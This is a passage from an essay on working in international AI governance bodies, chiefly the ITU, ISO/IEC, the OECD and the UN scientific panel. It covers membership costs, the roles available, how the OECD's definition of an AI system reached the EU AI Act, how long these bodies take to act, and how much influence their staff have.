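At the ITU, the first step is to work for a member organisation or persuade one to join. The ITU charges companies 31,800 Swiss francs a year for full membership of its standards sector, or 10,600 francs to join a single study group as an associate. Universities in developed countries pay 3,975 francs. Small firms and organisations in poorer countries can get lower rates.

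Associates and academics, the cheaper categories of ITU membership, can submit proposals, comment on drafts and serve as editors, according to ITU's *Membership categories*. Of the three categories, only full members can chair a study group or take part in final decisions, so a university researcher could write most of an ITU standard but have no say in its approval.

#### Why employers pay

Standards work is expensive even where joining a committee costs little. Under ISO/IEC procedures, the cost of a standard includes travel and the value of experts' time. Austrian Standards' *Participate in Committees* lists "personnel, time and financial resources" among the things an expert needs. ISO (2020) warns that accepting an appointment is a commitment to participate actively.

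Employers pay because they expect to benefit. In a testimonial for ISO, an executive at the chemicals company Bayer says taking part ensures "that our interests gain attention". The head of a small Swedish safety-equipment company says it helps his firm plan future designs early. Both are good reasons, but they apply mainly to companies with products to sell and staff to spare. People who might be harmed by an AI system rarely have an employer who will send them to a working group for years.

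JTC 21 has a task group that tries to widen participation, and it reviews the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). ETUC has also contributed to the AI risk and quality management standards.

A few nonprofits pay people to represent the wider public interest in standards work. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Standards Researcher* describes a full-time post at SaferAI, based in Paris or London, or remote for exceptional candidates. The researcher drafts standards for ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and the American standards institute NIST, argues for precise wording in committee and travels to two to six meetings a year. In early 2024 another nonprofit, the AI Standards Lab, sought two or three analysts to turn AI safety research into text for JTC 21, on contracts of eight to twelve months at $25 to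 $35 an hour. These jobs suit people who write precisely and have the patience for long debates about wording.

### Representing a government

Delegates can commit their governments, which no outside expert can do. Their governments choose and pay them. According to the OECD, delegates to its Working Party on AI Governance are mainly the officials responsible for AI policy in their own countries. The usual way to become a delegate is therefore to work in a ministry that handles AI, where international meetings are one part of the job.

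The other way to take part is to join the foreign service. According to *Diplomacy*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, a charity that researches high-impact careers, junior and mid-level diplomats abroad write reports for their capital, with assessments and recommendations. They also prepare senior officials for meetings with their foreign counterparts. 80,000 Hours thinks the job will increasingly require technical or scientific training, which most diplomats lack, so someone who understands AI could stand out.

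However, rising through the ranks can take decades, and the United States has about 200 ambassadorships for more than 8,000 generalist foreign service officers. New diplomats have little control over their first postings and may have to promote policies they disagree with. The reviewers also warn that many diplomats never get to shape a high-profile policy.

The writers have 20 years' combined experience of American diplomacy, and their advice on becoming a diplomat is mainly about the United States. Applicants there take a written test, submit essays, attend a day-long assessment and pass medical and security checks. Successful candidates join a ranked list, and drop off it if the State Department does not hire them within 18 months. Other countries recruit differently, and the reviewers suggest that diplomats from smaller countries may advance faster and have more influence.

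The foreign service is a risky choice for someone who only wants to work on AI, because a generalist may spend years on consular work or trade. American civil servants, by contrast, usually apply for a particular job and tend to specialise, according to the review. A specialist post in a ministry is probably the better choice.

Delegates to the UN help decide how its scientific panel on AI is set up, as Oweke's account of the talks shows. Before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The delegates could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's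 working methods open. The panel's 40 members now work under that resolution.

### Briefing the delegates

Few diplomats have time to become experts on AI, and some nonprofits specialise in helping them. The best-known example in Geneva is probably the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank founded in 2021 that has focused on AI since 2023.

Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes the institute's three-part briefing series for countries' missions to the UN in Geneva and its courses in English and French for missions in New York. The institute's staff have also demonstrated AI systems to diplomats and run workshops to support the negotiations on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. They responded to successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact in 2024 and advise some policymakers privately. The profile is favourable and does not show which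 advice governments followed.

The nonprofit hires and pays its staff much as any employer would, without nationality quotas or a government sponsor, but there are few such jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* page lists no open roles. There are other openings in Geneva. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Specialist, AI and International Security* is a full-time post there that involves organising discussions between governments and industry and writing short briefs. It appeared alongside three other posts in the city, on American AI policy, technical AI governance, and AI and biosecurity.

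### Access and freedom to speak

Staff members have the steadiest access. They see drafts early, prepare the meetings and know which governments object to what. But they have to stay neutral in public, and at the OECD a committee of governments normally clears what they write.

Members of the UN panel have more freedom than staff, since they publish findings without UN approval, keep their own jobs and hold their own opinions. Their co-chairs can also brief governments directly at the General Assembly up to twice a year. ONE AI experts may also say what they think, provided they do not claim to speak for the OECD. But they cannot disclose the group's discussions or documents without permission, and because they meet only every six to eight weeks, they see much less than the secretariat does.

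Standards writers who become editors can have more control over a text than most OECD or UN staff. How freely they can argue depends on who pays them. A company's engineer will find it hard to support a requirement that would delay the company's product, which is the main reason to want some nonprofit staff to take part.

Delegates can enter closed negotiations and block a text, but they have to defend their government's position even when they think it is wrong. Nonprofit staff can criticise anyone, but they attend by invitation, and an institute that embarrasses the diplomats it advises may not be invited back.

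People can also move between these roles. As a think-tank fellow, Oweke has written that UN bodies fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own at one another's expense. Publishing that would have been much harder for him as a negotiator, and almost impossible for a UN staff member.

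## How much influence does this work have, and how quickly?

*Program manager in international organisations* is the 80,000 Hours review that deals most directly with these employers, but it is short, old and not about AI. It covers bodies such as the World Bank, the World Health Organisation and the UN, and relies on figures from 2012. The reviewers call the profile exploratory and say they do not yet understand the area well. They recommend the career only to people who are better suited to it than to the charity's other recommended careers.

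Their argument is mainly about money. They estimate that these organisations spend between $1 million and $10 million per employee on programmes. Because it is hard to give staff the right incentives, they think a capable and altruistic person could do a lot of good by helping to spend that money better, though they are "highly uncertain" how much.

The estimate relies on a figure for World Bank allocations that looks far too low. The reviewers divide $41.8 billion, which they give as the bank's allocations over five years, by roughly 7,000 staff. That comes to about $6 million per employee, or $1.2 million a year. But according to Bretton Woods Project's *World bank lending falls by 20 per cent* (2011), the bank's main lending arm committed $103.8 billion in just the three financial years from 2009 to 2011. For the 2012 financial year, the World Bank Group (2012) reported $20.6 billion from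 that arm and $14.7 billion from the fund for the poorest countries. Together, these come to about $5 million per employee in a single year, using the reviewers' staff count.

Commitments overstate spending, because the main arm paid out only about two-thirds of what it committed in those three years. Much of the money is also loans that borrowers repay. Even so, the corrected figure falls within the reviewers' range, so the error only slightly weakens their case for the World Bank.

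The World Bank's financing is still a reason to work there. The bank approved about $80.8 billion in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Strategic Resources*. The OECD's AI team, the UN scientific panel and SC 42 have no loans to approve. Their budgets mostly go on people and meetings, so their budget per staff member would be close to a salary. Any influence they have depends on governments and companies using what they write.

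### Where 80,000 Hours stands on AI

In its 2023 review of AI governance careers, 80,000 Hours judged that work in international organisations, and in governments other than the American one, generally has less impact "in expectation" than US government work, though it complements that work. This was mainly because the United States can regulate the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. But 80,000 Hours also called the OECD the most prominent international actor on AI policy so far, and it expected AI treaties and international regulation to come at some point.

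It cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Biological Weapons Convention and the IPCC as precedents for them. The atomic agency has inspectors, the weapons convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the IPCC assesses evidence. AI now has a rough equivalent of the IPCC but no body like the atomic agency.

More recent reviews by 80,000 Hours still emphasise the United States and leave out the OECD. *AI policy in the US government* calls the federal government "likely to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world". *AI policy and strategy research* includes the shape of international AI governance among the hard questions for researchers, but lists no international organisation among its top employers. *Technical governance* recommends auditors, think tanks, companies and governments, and does not mention the ITU, ISO or the OECD.

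The charity seems not to have examined international organisations closely since AI became its main concern, so this is not a verdict against them. It says its list of research employers is not exhaustive, and its job board still describes the OECD AI Policy Observatory as a key international player. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* also argues that introducing AI safely may require unprecedented international coordination.

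### How an OECD definition got into law

The strongest evidence of influence comes from the OECD, starting with its effect on the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and India as well as many OECD members. The OECD adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019. Eighteen days later, G20 ministers issued their own AI principles under the same ten headings. In their Osaka declaration in June, G20 leaders welcomed the ministers' text and acknowledged that it came from the OECD.

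Japan had a lot to do with this. It belonged to both the OECD and the G20, chaired the G20 that year, and had been pressing for international AI principles since 2016. The OECD provided a text when Japan wanted one for its G20 agenda. It is much harder to find anything that China or Russia did differently because of the G20 principles.

The definition of an AI system has had more effect, because laws need one. The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition, and companies that break its most serious prohibitions face fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The table compares successive drafts.

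| Text | Date | Whose objectives? | What makes it AI? | Outputs named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, first version | May 2019 | "Human-defined" | A machine-based system with some autonomy | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| European Commission's proposal | April 2021 | "Human-defined" | Software that uses a technique on an attached list | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
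| European Parliament's position | June 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | A machine-based system with some autonomy | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, revised version | November 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | It infers from its input how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | It infers from its input how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |

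The EU AI Act's final definition of an AI system is nearly the same as the OECD's revised definition, which came out a month before EU negotiators reached political agreement. According to an introductory paragraph of the Act, the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. The most important change was dropping the Commission's list of techniques, which would have tied the law to the methods of 2021.

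The OECD deserves only part of the credit, because it and the EU borrowed from each other. The Commission's draft included "content" two and a half years before the OECD's definition did, and the Parliament's text included "explicit or implicit" five months before the OECD published that phrase. European officials attend the OECD's meetings, so the two texts probably developed together. The OECD also had much more influence on which systems the Act covers than on what their makers must do. The EU devised the bans, risk categories and fines itself.

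The OECD definition has spread beyond the EU. The Council of Europe's AI treaty uses the 2023 version almost word for word. The US Congress put the 2019 version into the National AI Initiative Act, and California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, uses wording very close to the 2023 version. OECD wording has therefore reached the law of the state where several of the leading AI companies are based, regardless of the federal government's view of international AI governance.

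When the OECD revises its wording, it can't change other texts that have already copied it. Congress, for example, enacted the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives" in January 2021, and the OECD dropped the phrase less than three years later.

### What limits the influence

A government that ignores the AI Principles faces no penalty, and it is hard to tell whether a government that follows them would have done the same anyway. The OECD's *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026) describes a revised report on how relevant the organisation's work is and how much it contributes to policy, "as reported by officials in Member governments". This is a better measure than downloads, but those officials help to set the OECD's programme, and they can find a report useful without changing a law because of it.

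Texts that rivals agree on also tend to be general. China and the United States could both accept the G20 principles partly because a phrase like "human-centred values" commits neither to anything specific. OECD texts tend to be general for a similar reason: the Council normally needs every member's agreement, so one determined government can block stronger wording.

The United States may be that government. In August 2025 it let the UN resolution creating the scientific panel pass by consensus, but when the General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, it demanded a recorded vote and voted against the appointments. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should return to peace and security,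 human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

The United States lost the vote by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies including Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and the EU's members welcomed the panel.

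The result still matters less than the fact that the United States was on the losing side. The US government cannot stop the panel from publishing, but the panel depends on evidence held mostly by American companies, and only the US government could compel them to provide it. The accusation that the UN wants to regulate AI is also a strange objection to this panel, because its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

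The panel's supporters wanted different things from it. UNRIC reports that China asked for capacity-building in poorer countries to be a "core issue", while Britain stressed scientific rigour and wanted the panel to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreements. Forty unpaid experts will struggle to satisfy both, and if they try to please everyone, they may say less about the most dangerous systems.

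80,000 Hours warns that governance work can also do harm by giving people the false impression that someone is managing a risk. A non-binding safety principle could have that effect, and so could an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if a buyer takes it as proof that a model is safe.

### How long it takes

The UN's member states agreed to create the panel on 22 September 2024, set it up on 26 August 2025 and appointed its members on 12 February 2026, just under 17 months after the agreement. Minkara notes that the advisory body that proposed the panel had already spent nearly a year studying the gaps in international discussions.

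AI changed a lot over that period. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 25-fold, for example from one hour to 25 hours, in the 17 months between governments agreeing on the panel and appointing it.

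This is an illustration, not a measurement of those particular months. In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling every seven months, which would make the growth only about fivefold. But it put the longest tasks at about an hour then and at up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks, so 25-fold is at least the right order of magnitude for a period of this length. Longer tasks also do not directly mean greater danger or a greater need for a UN panel.

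Other bodies have been both faster and slower:

| What they produced | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Decision to convene experts, May 2018 | Adoption, May 2019 | 12 |
| UN scientific panel | Agreement in principle, September 2024 | Appointment, February 2026 | 17 |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (AI vocabulary) | SC 42's first meeting, April 2018 | Publication, July 2022 | 51 |

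The OECD had the advantages of an existing secretariat and committee, fairly like-minded members, and a non-binding text. The AI Act took more than three times as long, so slowness is not unique to international organisations.

Delays matter more for technical standards than for general principles. A principle such as accountability has hardly dated since 2019. The vocabulary standard came out four months before ChatGPT, and SC 42 then had to start amending it to cover generative AI. A standard for testing advanced models would probably date even faster, because the models it describes may be obsolete before the final ballot.

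A body can work much faster once it exists. The UN panel published its first report less than five months after its appointment, and its brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face came out in September. Most of the delay came from negotiating the panel's creation, which governments do not have to repeat each year. If a serious AI accident made them want an international assessment, they could ask the existing panel for one.

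### What one staff member can change

Political scientists have long asked whether secretariats have influence of their own or merely do what governments tell them. Steffen Eckhard and Jörn Ege reviewed the evidence in *International bureaucracies and their influence on policy-making* (2016) and found that secretariats do affect policy. Much of this research consists of case studies, which can show how staff made a difference in one negotiation but give little indication of how large the difference usually is.

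Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner compared nine environmental secretariats in *Managers of Global Change* (2009). Secretariats with similar formal powers differed considerably in influence, partly because of their staff's expertise and leadership. Influence also depended on the kind of problem. The OECD's environment staff had influence through data and persuasion, while governments with a lot of money at stake gave the UN's climate secretariat very little room to act.

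AI work probably includes both situations. Few governments care enough about the definition of an AI incident to fight over it, so a well-prepared official can shape it. Limits on the development of advanced models would be more like climate policy, and a delegation would soon object if an official tried to steer those talks.

Staff in these AI teams seldom publish accounts of their own influence, unsurprisingly given that their job requires neutrality. Perhaps the closest is *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained* (2023), by Karine Perset, who led the OECD's AI unit, and two outside experts, Stuart Russell and Marko Grobelnik. They explain the revision phrase by phrase. "Human-defined" was removed because a system can acquire objectives that nobody wrote down. A language model, for example, learns some objectives by imitating human text and others from human feedback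 in training.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has warned for years about machines that pursue the wrong objectives. The words "explicit or implicit" in European law now reflect a version of that concern. He and his co-authors could not have put them there alone, since member states had to agree to the OECD's text and EU legislators had to agree to the EU's. But someone had to notice the problem, draft a fix and explain it to officials who are not computer scientists.

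OECD staff have also worked on a questionnaire that AI companies can use to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD launched this voluntary reporting framework in February 2025, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first companies to commit to it. Companies can still give vague answers, but these are easier to spot when the questions are precise, so the officials who write the questions have some influence over what the public learns.

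A junior analyst has less scope, since a committee can delete a sentence that took a month to research. The analyst can still influence smaller choices, such as which country's law to use as an example or which specialist to suggest for a panel. 80,000 Hours argues that even fairly junior people in the US government can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to experts. Delegates with crowded portfolios rely similarly on secretariat staff. But OECD delegates still have to persuade a ministry at home, whereas a US official may be advising someone who can issue a rule.

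That distance from the final decision is a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours thinks implementing policy is often a bigger bottleneck than having good ideas, and most OECD and UN work on AI is closer to developing ideas than to implementing them. Technical standards are the main exception. In its technical governance review, 80,000 Hours describes how the United States restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold in October 2022. Within months, Nvidia had a new chip for Chinese customers, with one specification altered just enough to fall below the threshold. An editor who spots a similar loophole in a draft test for AI models can close it before anyone relies on the standard, provided the company engineers on the committee don't persuade the other members against the change.
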